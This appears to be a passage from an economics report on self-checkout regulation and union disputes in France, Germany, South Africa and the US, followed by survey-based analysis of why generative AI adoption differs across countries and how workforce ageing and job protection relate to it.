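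The supermarket group Casino was the best-known user of this opening. In August 2019, trade unionists and yellow-vest protesters demonstrated at its hypermarket in Angers when it first opened on a Sunday afternoon without cashiers. That October, labour inspectors visited three other Casino supermarkets after 1 p.m. and found workers from an outside company helping customers at the automatic tills, according to the Cour de cassation (2022), France's highest court for such cases.

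That judgment confirmed strict limits on the practice, which a later record of the Assemblée nationale sets out. Shops may have security guards, but the guards cannot advise customers or help them at the tills, and the alcohol, meat and fish sections must stay closed. In another case, the Cour de cassation (2024) upheld an order requiring an employer to stop using staff after 1 p.m. on Sundays. French shops can still open without cashiers, but they cannot avoid the rule by replacing them with another firm's staff.

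#### The German dispute

German law restricts when shops may open, not only when their staff may work. The supermarket chain Tegut opened small automated shops called "teo" in the state of Hesse. According to the retail association HDE (2024), the state's highest administrative court found that even shops without staff must close on Sundays, because the law protects Sunday rest as well as employees. A legal opinion submitted to Hesse's parliament, the Hessischer Landtag (2024), argued that the court had gone too far, because a shop in the legal sense had traditionally required personal contact between buyer and seller.

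Zukunft des Einkaufens reports that the service workers' union Verdi and the churches insisted on Sunday closing, and that talks called by the state's labour ministry failed. Many small rural councils with no other supermarket nearby opposed Sunday closing. The Catholic bishops' office acknowledged the councils' need in its evidence to the Hessischer Landtag (2024).

The councils and Tegut won. Later in 2024, Hesse changed its law to let fully automated shops of up to 120 square metres open on Sundays, and 25 teo shops resumed Sunday opening, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Teo-Minimarkets in Hessen open again on Sundays*. Ordinary shops must still close on Sundays. In a February document, the Hessischer Landtag (2026) notes that they can open around the clock on the other six days and that the constitution leaves little room to relax the Sunday rule further. The law had blocked unstaffed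 shops, but it now gives them an advantage over their staffed competitors.

Other German states are having the same argument. In 2025 Bavaria allowed small automated shops to open on Sundays, despite an objection in the files of the Bayerischer Landtag that large chains would put them in busy areas and drive out local shops with staff. In November 2025 the opposition in Saarland, the CDU-Landtagsfraktion, introduced a similar bill, the *Gesetz zur Öffnung personallos betriebener Kleinstsupermärkte außerhalb der allgemeinen Ladenöffnungszeiten (Minimarkt-Gesetz)* (2025). Sonntagsallianz Baden-Württemberg, an alliance of churches and unions, opposes that state's plan because it would apply in towns as well as in villages without a shop.

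### Union opposition in South Africa

In 2016 the supermarket chain Pick n Pay installed six self-service tills at a branch in Cape Town. ITWeb reported at the time that the trade union federation COSATU and its retail union, SACCAWU, planned a boycott, although the company promised that nobody would lose a job. Pick n Pay ended the trial two years later.

The company said it ended the trial because there had been no further developments to the system, according to The Herald's *Checkers’ cashierless concept store ‘doomed to fail’*, so this may not have been a union victory. The wage calculation suggests that the trial might have failed even without union opposition. Another obstacle, SACCAWU said, was that many South African shoppers have no bank account and could not pay by card, as SA Labour News reported. Unemployment of over 30% makes opposition to labour-saving machines easy to understand,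 and it also makes cashiers easy to find.

South African retailers have kept experimenting with self-checkout. Shoprite, the country's largest retailer, has self-checkouts in its UNIQ clothing shops that detect radio tags on the goods, according to a Microsoft case study. In 2026 it was also testing trolleys that let customers scan and pay as they shop. According to Cape Argus (2026), Shoprite says the trial has harmed no existing jobs and has created new ones, such as assistants who guide customers, but the trade union federation COSATU warns of future job losses. COSATU concedes that self-service has not yet caused large job losses, according to Supermarket & Retailer.

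SACCAWU's main dispute with Pick n Pay is now over a restructuring. In May 2026 the union was preparing to resist the plan, which COSATU said threatened 22,000 jobs, Daily News (2026) reported. The company denied that it wanted a permanent cut in jobs and said it needed more flexible staffing and terms closer to those of its competitors. If the restructuring made labour cheaper, the case for self-checkout would weaken further.

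### American rules on staffing

In the US, unions have turned to legislatures. Only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, so bargaining alone cannot control self-checkout in most shops. In 2019 Oregon's union federation proposed a ballot measure to limit each grocery store to two machines, but it never reached the ballot (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026, *From Long Beach to Providence*). Newer proposals require more staff instead of capping machines, and several have passed.

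The first was in Long Beach, California, where an ordinance took effect in September 2025. Large grocery stores and drugstores there must have one employee for every three self-checkout machines and limit customers using them to 15 items. Supporters presented the ordinance mainly as a measure against theft and violence in shops, according to the City of Long Beach's *Grocery Store and Retail Drug Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (2025), so the shops' own losses helped the union's case.

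In August 2026 the city reported that 10 of 13 affected stores had closed their self-checkout lanes completely and the other three had restricted them, according to Donegan (2026) in *Monday Morning Coffee*. Retailers complained about complicated rules, longer queues and the risk of lawsuits, while unions said workloads had become lighter and stores safer. Retailers who want the rules relaxed have a reason to stress the harm, but the closures make economic sense. In the German example, the same ratio would require a second attendant and turn the gain of €31,000 into a loss of €17,000. Even excluding the cost of the machines, the shop would gain only €8,000 a year.

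Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, also in California, adopted similar ordinances in 2026. Rosenquist and Stilley describe the same ratio of staff to machines in both cities, but Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026) lists only a requirement for one staffed lane and limits on what customers can buy at the machines. Costa Mesa will review its rules in 2027.

In June 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to restrict grocery self-checkout by law. From 1 January 2027, grocery stores there must run one staffed till for every three self-checkout machines in use, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026). The ratio applies only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and fines cannot exceed $500 a day. Supporters cited older shoppers as well as jobs, and the governor thanked the local grocery workers' union for its help, according to the General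 Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026).

Most other bills have failed or stalled. Those in Connecticut and Washington State died in 2026. A California bill failed in 2024, and the state's Senate passed another in June 2025. LegiScan's *Grocery retail store and retail drug establishment employees* (2025) last recorded that bill in an Assembly committee, and the legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August 2026. The campaign has continued in cities. In October 2026, a San Francisco supervisor proposed requiring one cashier for every three machines (Hughes, 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts*).

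## Generative AI at work: the gaps between countries

Generative AI is much better documented than self-checkout because researchers have asked workers and firms in dozens of countries the same questions about it. Bick and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with the US, surveying workers there and in Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They collected about 5,000 responses per country in May and June 2025, and about 3,000 in January and February 2026.

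The respondents came from online panels, so they may be more comfortable with technology than the average worker. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's workforce, and their American figures for ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that included people without internet access.

### The United States and six European countries

In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 36.3% in Britain, 25.6% in Italy and an average of 32% in the six European countries. American workers spent 5.2% of their working hours using AI, about double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

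Dividing 5.2% by 43% suggests that American users spent about 12% of their working time with AI, or nearly five hours of a 40-hour week. Users across all seven countries averaged 3.2 hours. These figures are rough because respondents chose from broad ranges and the researchers counted "more than 4 hours" a day as four.

The US also pulled further ahead between the two surveys. The share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points there, but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. With samples of this size, each change has a margin of error of about two points, so use in those three countries may have been flat or grown modestly.

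Americans use AI more than Europeans do, but the gap is smaller outside work than at work. Depending on the country, American use is 11% to 41% higher outside work and 18% to 68% higher at work. Much of the gap therefore seems to arise in the workplace, and a general European reluctance to use AI cannot fully explain it.

### The mix of workers and firms

Much the same kinds of people use AI at work in all seven countries. Use is 25 percentage points higher among graduates than among other workers, and 14 points higher among workers aged up to 45 than among older ones. In every country, it exceeds 50% in computing and mathematical jobs and is below 27% in personal services. Use also varies with workplace size. In the US, 53% of workers in establishments with more than 250 employees use AI, compared with 26% in those with fewer than ten. Americans have no clear lead over Europeans in these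 smallest establishments.

A country with fewer graduates, software firms or large employers should therefore use less AI even if its workers behave exactly like similar Americans. To measure this composition effect, Bick and colleagues used a standard method called an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition:

A(E) − A(US) = [X(E) − X(US)] × b(US) + X(E) × [b(E) − b(US)]

Here A is the share of workers using AI, in a European country (E) or the US. X is the mix of workers and firms, and b is how strongly each characteristic goes with AI use. The first term is the composition effect, and the second is the difference between similar workers in the two countries. (The paper prints X(US) in the second term, but the two terms add up to the gap only with X(E).)

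Suppose 40% of American workers are graduates, and 58% of graduates and 33% of other workers use AI. Overall use is then 43%. Suppose also that in a European country 30% of workers are graduates, and 50% of graduates and 25% of other workers use AI. Overall use there is 32.5%. The smaller share of graduates accounts for 0.10 × (58 − 33) = 2.5 points of the 10.5-point gap. The other 8 points come from lower use within both groups.

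With the real data, the average gap is 10.9 points, and composition (the mix of workers and firms) accounts for 6.1 points, or about 55%. Occupation, industry and firm size make up two-thirds of the composition effect, while age, education and sex make up the rest. Composition accounts for the whole gap in Sweden but leaves much of it unexplained in Germany, France and Italy. Britain's mix is slightly more favourable to AI use than America's, so composition makes Britain's lower use harder to explain.

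A gap caused by differences in the mix of jobs can still reflect national institutions and past choices. Europe has fewer technology jobs partly because its software industry is smaller, and slow adoption of computers may be one reason it is smaller.

### Employers that encourage AI

Bick and colleagues found that an employer's encouragement predicts AI use better than anything else they measured. Among workers whose employer provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if not. Among workers whose employer provided tools but neither encouragement nor training, 21% used AI. Training made no difference once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools.

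In the US, 48% of employees say their employer encourages them to use AI, compared with 24% in France and Italy, according to Bick and colleagues. With encouragement added, the decomposition accounts for more than 95% of the gap with the US in five of the six European countries, and 67% in Britain. Encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the average gap. This overlaps with the 55% due to composition, because employers tend to promote AI in the same large firms and skilled occupations where its use is common.

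Such a complete explanation is somewhat suspect. A firm may start to encourage AI because its staff already use it, and people who use AI are more likely to notice a manager's message about it. Encouragement is also so close to adoption that using it to explain the gap mostly leaves open why American employers encourage AI more.

#### Management practices

Better management may help explain the gaps between countries. Studies of earlier information technology found that American firms invested more in it and gained more from it, largely because of how they managed people. The World Management Survey scored the management of manufacturers in many countries in 2013 and 2014 by interviewing their managers. Across nine countries, these scores correlate at 0.83 with the share of firms that used AI in production in 2025. AI could not have raised scores from a decade earlier, but a third factor,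 such as a skilled workforce, could have raised both the scores and AI use.

Evidence from within countries also links good management to AI use. In Britain in 2023, only 2% of the worst-managed tenth of firms used AI, compared with 20% of the best-managed tenth. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer rewards performance, promotes people for it and acts when someone performs badly. AI use was 9.6 points higher where employers scored one standard deviation higher on these practices. The link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the encouragement, tools and training that employers provide, which suggests that these firms increase AI use by promoting it and not just by rewarding results.

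None of this proves that management causes adoption. Well-managed firms may attract workers who would have used AI anyway, and they may have better computer systems. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) says that if management is a key driver, narrowing the AI gap may require narrowing the management gap first. An experiment that encouraged AI use in randomly chosen firms would be a better test.

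A low score on the three questions about management may also partly reflect a country's labour institutions. Collective agreements often limit pay for individual performance, and employment protection makes it harder to dismiss someone who performs badly.

### Time saved and productivity

Firms in countries that use AI less have more reason to catch up if AI saves them money. Bick and colleagues asked users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the savings were 2.3% of working hours in the US, 1.8% in Britain and 1.0% in France. For each hour they spent using AI, users would have needed about 0.6 extra hours without it.

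Productivity has also grown faster in industries that use more AI. In the US, industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher had 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to their earlier trends. Reported time savings alone are too small to explain this. American users say AI saves them 6.1% of their hours, so 10 points more users should save only about 0.6% of an industry's hours. Either AI helps in ways that workers do not count as saved time, or industries that were already improving adopted it first.

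The study found no clear link between AI use and employment in an industry. Using European data from 2024, Henseke also detected no effect of AI adoption on whether workers said technology had removed some of their tasks or created new ones.

### European firms since 2021

Eurostat has the longest comparable series. Among EU firms with at least ten employees, 7.7% used AI in 2021, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025 (Business Forum, *Romanian companies fall behind on AI usage, says Eurostat*, 2025). The share was 8.1% in 2023 (Gruppo TIM, *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union*, 2026), so nearly all the growth came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

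These figures cover more than generative AI. In 2025, 11.8% of firms used AI to analyse written language, the most common use, while 8.8% used it to generate written or spoken language, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Even so, Bick and colleagues found that countries where more firms use AI also tend to have more workers using generative AI, with a correlation of 0.73 across 33 countries.

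The order of countries hardly changed from 2021 to 2025, and the rank correlation between any two of those years is above 0.8. The table compares the top two and bottom three EU countries, using 2023 figures reported by TechRound and 2025 figures reported by Business Forum.

| Share of firms using AI (%) | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15.2 | 42.0 | 2.8 |
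| Finland | 15.1 | 37.8 | 2.5 |
| EU | 8.1 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| Poland | 3.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Bulgaria | 3.6 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| Romania | 1.5 | 5.2 | 3.5 |

The gap between Denmark and Romania grew from 14 points to 37, although Romania's rate rose faster in proportion. Across all surveyed countries, the standard deviation of adoption rates roughly doubled, from 4.9 points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025, but it shrank relative to the EU average, which rose to 2.6 times its 2021 level. Countries that follow the same S-shaped curve also move apart if some start later than others, so the widening does not show that the trailing countries will settle at a lower level.

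The US would rank close to the Netherlands and below Denmark, Finland and Sweden, with an estimated 34% of firms using AI. It had no comparable figure for early 2025, so Bick and colleagues derived this one from the share of American firms that used AI in production. The US leads these countries more clearly in how much workers use AI than in how many firms use it.

#### Germany in 2026

Eurostat released its 2025 figures in December 2025, and the EU total for 2026 was not yet out in early December 2026. Germany has already published its 2026 figures, which show that the share of firms using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In 2025 Germany ranked eighth in the EU, and the share of its firms using AI ranged from 23% among those with 10 to 49 employees to 57% in the largest size group, according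 to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026).

Other surveys, which are not comparable with Eurostat's, give higher figures for 2026. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, put the share of German companies using AI at 57% in September, in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). A European Commission survey found that 42% of small and mid-sized EU firms used AI or "algorithmic management" (software that helps to direct staff), according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Most of those firms described their use as limited and experimental.

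### Exposure, computers and training in 35 countries

Seven countries are too few to test many national explanations. Henseke used the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which interviewed a random sample of workers face to face in 35 countries. When asked whether they used AI such as ChatGPT at work, 12% said yes. National rates ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Most interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so these rates are far below today's, but the differences between workers and between countries are still informative.

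Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up or perform. Henseke measures an occupation's exposure as the share of its workers whose jobs are among the most exposed fifth. AI use was 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of occupations and almost 25% in the most exposed fifth. It was 10.1 percentage points higher in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed, or 4.9 points higher after adjusting for workers' skills, computer use, industry and workplace.

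This increase in AI use with exposure, which Henseke calls the exposure–adoption gradient, is steep in some countries and almost flat in others. In Romania and Portugal, even people in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. Countries with more AI use overall also had steeper gradients, with a correlation of 0.89. Henseke argues that this is not automatic, because AI use could rise by the same number of percentage points in all occupations. But the correlation is weaker evidence of special national conditions than it looks, because the gradient would also double if use doubled in every occupation, for example from 2% to 4% in one and from 10% to 20% in another.

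Regular computer use at work is the best national predictor of the gradient, with a correlation of 0.88. Henseke then looked for other predictors among countries with similar computer use.

| National characteristic | Correlation with the gradient, given computer use |
|---|---|
| Share of workers who received training | 0.49 |
| Jobs that require abstract thinking | 0.41 |
| Employees' influence at work | 0.19 |
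| GDP per worker | 0.04 |
| Share of workers with higher education | −0.13 |
| Self-employment | −0.18 |

Only the first two are statistically significant. The training can be of any kind, not just in AI, so it may indicate a workforce that is used to learning new tools. The result for GDP suggests that richer European countries use more AI mainly because more of their people work at computers.

#### Why employee influence matters only within countries

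Henseke measured influence by asking employees whether managers consult them on objectives, whether they help to improve how work is done, whether they can affect important decisions and whether they can apply their own ideas. Among people in the same occupation, those with more influence were more likely to turn exposure into use, even after accounting for education, training and job content. Yet countries where employees have more influence on average did not have clearly steeper gradients.

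The two results are compatible because influence varies much more between individuals than between national averages, and its estimated effect is modest. One standard deviation more influence steepens the gradient by 1.6 points. If two countries' averages differed by a hypothetical 0.3 standard deviations, their gradients would differ by only about half a point, which national differences in computer use could easily hide.

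The correlation of 0.19 is based on only 35 countries, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. Differences in influence between countries could therefore matter nearly as much as differences in training seem to, or not at all. The measure also doesn't capture the strength of unions or works councils, since a manager can consult staff without either.

#### Two readings of the same gap

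Henseke puts more weight on workers' skills, the content of their jobs and their influence over decisions, while Bick and colleagues put more on employers. This is partly because the European survey did not ask whether employers encouraged AI, and Bick and colleagues did not include influence over decisions in their decomposition.

Timing may also matter. In early 2024 many people were trying ChatGPT on their own, whereas by 2026 more employers had bought tools and set policies. German research cited in both papers found that workers often start using AI informally, but are almost twice as likely to use it if their firm has formally introduced it.

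Computer use and the mix of jobs are more useful for forecasting than encouragement from employers, even though encouragement explains more of the gap between countries. The first two change slowly, and statistical offices measure them regularly. Encouragement can change within months, so a forecaster would first have to predict what employers will do.

### Web traffic and company data

Studies of web traffic and AI companies' own records cover far more countries than the surveys, but they mix work with private use. Liu and Wang (2026) used visits to AI websites and Google searches to compare countries' use of AI in 2024. According to Henseke's summary, use was related to the share of young people, digital infrastructure, fluency in English, foreign investment, the share of services in the economy, and education and skills. In traffic data, a country with many students may rank higher than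 its use of AI at work would justify.

Microsoft uses anonymous records of activity on its own software to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI, adjusting for the devices people own and for internet access. For the second half of 2025, it put the United Arab Emirates first at 64%, followed by Singapore at 61%. France was at 44% and the US at 28%.

This reverses the order of France and the US in the worker surveys. Private use of AI does not seem to explain the reversal, because Bick and colleagues found that Americans also lead all six European countries in private use. Microsoft's adjustments, or the limits of what its software can detect, probably explain part of the discrepancy. Its figures are more reliable for following one country over time than for comparing countries that use different devices.

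Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has an index that divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population across the countries Anthropic serves. A value of 1 means that use is proportional to population. In August 2025, Israel had a value of 7.0, Singapore 4.6, the US 3.6 and both France and Germany a little under 2. The index covers a single product with many programmers among its users, and it also reflects Claude's popularity relative to its competitors. Because it counts conversations, a few heavy users can raise a country's value.

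### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea are among the four countries with the highest robot density, but they differ widely in AI use. According to Microsoft's figures for late 2025, 31% of working-age people in South Korea used AI, compared with just under 20% in Japan. On Anthropic's index, South Korea scored 3.7, slightly above the US, and Japan scored 1.9.

National surveys also show South Korea ahead of the United States. A Bank of Korea survey of about 5,500 workers in May and June 2025 found that 52% used generative AI for work. The bank described this as about twice the American rate, but its American figure was from 2024. Bick and colleagues put the US rate at about 39% in mid-2025, which makes South Korea's lead much smaller. The two surveys also used different questions and samples.

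A survey by Japan's communications ministry found that only 27% of people in Japan had ever used generative AI by early 2025, up from 9% a year earlier. The figure was 81% in China, 69% in the US and 59% in Germany. Online surveys like this may overstate use everywhere, but that would not explain why Japan was so far behind.

Age can explain only a little of the difference between Japan and South Korea. Microsoft's figures leave out people over working age. If the 14-point difference between younger and older workers in the US and Europe also holds in East Asia, a workforce with 10 percentage points more older workers would have a rate of AI use only 1.4 points lower. English fluency is also a poor explanation, since neither country is known for it.

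Microsoft attributes the rapid growth of AI use in South Korea in 2025 to government policy, better performance of AI models in Korean and a craze for AI-generated pictures that brought in new users. These reasons are plausible, but Microsoft did not test them against Japan, where models also improved in the local language and the government also promoted AI. In the Japanese survey, non-users most often said they had no need for AI, followed by not knowing how to use it. Bick and colleagues found that Americans are less likely than Europeans to give lack of usefulness as a reason for not using AI, and suggest that encouragement from employers may be why.

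Digital habits at work are the most promising explanation. Japanese offices were slow to give up paper forms, fax machines and personal seals, and the government removed most of its remaining requirements for floppy disks only in 2024. A company can have highly automated factories and still run its offices on paper. If the European link between computer use and AI use also holds in East Asia, it would favour South Korea. Neither Henseke nor Bick and colleagues covered Japan or South Korea, so the size of the effect is unknown.

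## Do ageing and job protection predict AI adoption?

Japan and South Korea both have ageing workforces and many robots, but South Koreans use AI far more. We can't learn much about the general effect of ageing from two countries, and two larger studies from August 2026 seem to disagree. Nguyen (2026), in *Aging Economies and AI Adoption*, found that firms in countries with older populations adopt more automation and AI. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that industries with many workers over 50 use less AI, and that strict job protection may also limit its use.

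### Automation and AI in 144 countries

Nguyen, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, used World Bank surveys of 89,380 firms in 144 countries from 2022 to 2025. The firms were asked to describe any new or improved process in their own words, and about 14,000 did. Nguyen used the language model Claude to sort these answers into three groups: those that mention AI, those that describe automation or robots without mentioning AI, and all others. A German firm that had replaced hand welding with robots counted as an adopter, but an Italian firm that had moved workers around to reduce downtime did not.

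This method identified 1,656 adopters, or 1.9% of all firms. As a check, Nguyen classified 50 answers by hand and agreed with Claude on 45.

Nguyen then compared firms of similar size and sector in countries with similar incomes and internet access. Where there were 10 more people aged 65 and over per 100 of working age, firms were 0.6 percentage points more likely to adopt, an increase of about 30% relative to the average of 1.9%. Firm size mattered more, since firms with at least 100 employees were 1.9 percentage points more likely to adopt than those with fewer than 20.

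The United Nations expects the world's old-age dependency ratio to rise by about 10 points between 2025 and 2050. On Nguyen's estimate, this would add 0.6 points to adoption over those 25 years, whereas the share of EU firms using AI rose by 6.5 points between 2024 and 2025. Ageing may help explain why countries differ, but it happens far too slowly to explain how fast AI is spreading.

Even the differences between countries are mostly due to things other than ageing. The old-age ratio alone explains 18% of the variation in Nguyen's adoption rates, about half the share that Acemoglu and Restrepo found for ageing and robots. Latin America, with an average ratio of 13, had a higher adoption rate than the high-income OECD countries, where the ratio was 28.

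#### Predicting today's age structure from the year 2000

Countries with older populations might adopt more for some other reason, such as better schools. Nguyen therefore used an instrument, a prediction of each country's current old-age ratio from its population in 2000. People aged 40 to 44 in 2000 were 65 to 69 in 2025, so the size of that group in 2000 largely determines how many people are in their late sixties now. If a country had a million people aged 40 to 44 in 2000, and 85% of people that age worldwide survived the next 25 years, the prediction would be 850,000 people aged 65 to 69 in 2025. Using worldwide survival rates keeps recent improvements in a country's own healthcare out of the calculation.

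With this instrument, the effect of a ten-point difference rose from 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points in a simpler version of the model. (The paper's text gives 0.07 and 0.09, but its coefficients imply ten times as much.)

The instrument makes it unlikely that the result comes from recent technology or investment changing the age structure, but it does less to rule out long-standing differences between countries. If countries that already had many middle-aged people in 2000 also had better schools or institutions, both estimates would be biased in the same direction, as Nguyen acknowledges. Acemoglu and Restrepo had stronger evidence for robots because they also followed countries over time.

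Another of Nguyen's results suggests that the old-age ratio reflects more than scarce labour. Among countries with the same national income per person, wages in the surveyed firms were about 40% higher where the ratio was ten points higher. Nguyen takes this as a sign that firms in older countries employ fewer but more productive workers. But a labour shortage alone is unlikely to raise wages that much, so these firms probably differ in other ways too, such as skills or management.

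### How much of this is about AI

Only 221 of the 1,656 adopters mentioned AI. Among all firms, a ten-point higher old-age ratio raised the chance of mentioning it by about 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 0.25%. This proportional increase is similar to that for automation in general, but only marginally significant.

The main result mostly concerns factory machines. Ageing had a clear effect on the broad measure in manufacturing but not in services, while service firms were more likely than manufacturers to mention AI. The survey also probably missed most everyday use of AI, because firms may not count staff using a chatbot as a new process. Denmark had the highest rate in Nguyen's data, with 15.5% of firms adopting either automation or AI, but when Eurostat asked about AI directly, it found that 42% of Danish firms used it in 2025.

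Ageing has a clearer link with selling AI. Firms in countries with older populations were more likely to have developed products that contain AI, and this result is statistically significant at the 5% level. Nguyen counted some familiar products as automation, such as a self-service cash register in Georgia. Customers who are short of workers may want such products, but a firm that sells AI does not necessarily use it in its own work.

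The estimates for rich countries are too imprecise to be of much use. Among 27 advanced economies, the effect of ten more points on the broad measure was about 0.7 percentage points, much the same as in the whole sample, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.4 to 2.8 points. These countries all have fairly old populations, which leaves little variation to study.

The result also depends on how Nguyen weights firms and measures ageing. When Nguyen weighted the firms to represent each country's private sector, the effect shrank and was no longer significant, probably because it is concentrated in large firms and most firms are small. Growth in the working-age population, a more direct measure of whether labour is becoming scarce, had no significant effect, and the sign of the estimate was the opposite of what labour scarcity would predict. Nguyen suggests that firms respond to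 how old a population has become rather than to recent changes in the supply of workers.

That explanation fits poorly with the evidence on robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo linked robots to changes in a population's age mix, and a ratio based on people over 65 added nothing to their results. Nguyen's main finding rests on such a ratio, so although both studies link ageing to automation, they disagree about which aspect of ageing matters. Nguyen also accepts that the data cannot show whether a shortage of middle-aged manual workers is the cause.

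### The age of an industry's staff

Cette and colleagues studied the age of each industry's own workers. They used Eurostat's figures on AI use from 2021 to 2025 for 24 industries in 15 EU countries, and measured workers' ages in 2019, before most of the growth in AI.

The researchers removed the effects of whatever applies to a whole country, such as its wealth, and whatever applies to an industry everywhere, such as how much of its work happens at a computer. This left the difference between, say, how much AI Italian construction uses and how much would be expected given AI use in Italy and in construction generally. They then checked whether industries that use less AI than expected have unusually old or young staff.

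AI use was higher where more workers were aged 25 to 49. Where their share was 8 percentage points higher, the share of firms using at least three AI technologies was about 1 point higher, compared with an average of 7.6%. Typical differences between industries in computing skills and training, or in investment in management and organisation, had about twice as large an effect.

Firms used slightly less AI where a larger share of workers were over 50. When that share was nine percentage points higher, the share of firms using three or more AI technologies was about 0.6 points lower, a difference that was only marginally significant. The share of workers over 50 had no significant effect on whether firms used any AI.

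Industries with many workers under 25 also used less AI. Younger people are more likely to use AI themselves, but Eurostat counts firms, and managers decide which systems a firm buys. Cette and colleagues suggest that prime-age workers have more experience on the job and less fear that AI will automate their tasks. They also considered whether insecure jobs explained the result for young workers, but leaving out shops, hotels and restaurants made little difference.

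The age of staff mattered less in industries where AI could speed up more of the work. The link between having many young workers and lower AI use disappeared in the most exposed industries, such as IT services. The disadvantage of having older staff was also smaller, although this result was weaker with other measures of how digital an industry is. Ageing staff may therefore be less of an obstacle to adoption in the industries where AI is most useful.

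### Which workers AI could replace

Industrial robots mostly replace manual workers, many of them in mid-career, whereas AI may be more of a threat to beginners. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies* (André and Schief, 2026) estimates exposure to AI by age, using the OECD's survey of adult skills. Total exposure, which includes both tasks AI could help with and tasks it could take over, was highest in mid-career. Differences in education, occupation and country explained part of this pattern. Exposure to automation alone fell quickly with age, because experience tends to complement AI.

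*Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, finds that American workers near retirement have jobs with as much total exposure to generative AI as those of mid-career workers. If so, the reason older Americans use AI less is not that it has less to offer in their jobs.

If AI mainly does the work of beginners, countries with few young people entering the workforce should have the strongest reason to adopt it. Nguyen's study roughly tests this by using birth rates 20 years earlier as a proxy for the number of people now starting work. Those birth rates had no significant effect on adoption. However, most of the adopters had automated physical production, so the result is weak evidence about office work.

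Ageing can also make it harder to reorganise work around AI. The Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* reports that older graduates often have jobs in which AI is more likely to help them than replace them. But older workers are less likely to change occupation, and they tend to stay unemployed for longer if they lose their job. Levy Yeyati's *Too Old to Adjust* (2026) presents a model in which displaced older workers are more likely to give up looking for work and less likely to complete retraining. Rapid automation therefore does more harm in an older society, even if its employers are short of staff.

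### Why the results on age are compatible

The studies measure the ages of different people and make different comparisons.

| Study | Whose age | What it compares | Technology | Adoption where people are older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | National population | Countries | Industrial robots | Higher |
| Nguyen | National population | Countries | Mostly automation, some AI | Higher |
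| Cette and colleagues | An industry's staff | Industries, after removing national differences | AI | Lower |
| Bick and colleagues | Individual workers | Workers | Generative AI | Lower |

When a population ages, all employers find it harder to hire workers, including those with young staff. Because this scarcity affects the whole country, the method Cette and colleagues used removes most of its effect. Their result shows only that industries with older staff tend to use less AI after accounting for national conditions.

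The invented figures below show how both patterns can occur together. Scarce labour raises AI use by 3 points in every industry in the older country, and in both countries AI use is 4 points lower in industries with older staff than in those with younger staff.

| | Younger country | Older country |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in industries with younger staff (%) | 10 | 13 |
| AI use in industries with older staff (%) | 6 | 9 |
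| Share of firms in industries with older staff (%) | 30 | 60 |
| AI use among all firms (%) | 8.8 | 10.6 |

The older country leads by 1.8 points instead of 3, because more of its firms have older staff. If scarce labour added only 1 point, the older country would be slightly behind. Ageing could therefore raise or lower a country's AI use overall.

The type of technology also matters. Much of today's AI is useful only if employees choose to work with it, so their age can affect adoption directly. A carmaker, by contrast, can use welding robots even if the welders they replace dislike them and never learn to use them. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing led to more robots in industries that rely on middle-aged workers. Firms bought the robots because those workers were becoming scarce. The result for workers aged 25 to 49 looks similar, but the reason is nearly the opposite, since industries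 seem to use more AI when they have plenty of these workers.

National ageing remains a reasonable predictor of the adoption of robots and similar machines. It deserves little weight in either direction when forecasting the use of AI in offices in rich countries, because nobody has measured the effect of scarce labour there precisely enough to compare it with the effect of older staff. Workers' age predicts which people and industries will use AI better than it predicts which countries will.

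### Job protection and turnover

With only 15 countries, Cette and colleagues could not easily separate the effect of employment protection from other national differences, so they asked whether countries with strict rules on hiring and firing have especially low AI use in the industries where workers change jobs most often.

Firms in these industries adjust their workforce more through hiring and dismissals, so strict rules should affect them more. The researchers measured turnover with American data because European law may affect turnover in Europe. Another invented example shows what they estimated.

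| Firms using at least three AI technologies (%) | Lenient law | Strict law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-turnover industry | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| High-turnover industry | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The estimate is the difference between the two gaps, or 3 points. It excludes the 2 points that the industries share, because these could come from the law, weaker management or any other difference between the countries. If strict law reduced AI use by the same amount in every industry, the estimate would be zero, so it cannot show how much a country's overall AI use would rise if it relaxed its law.

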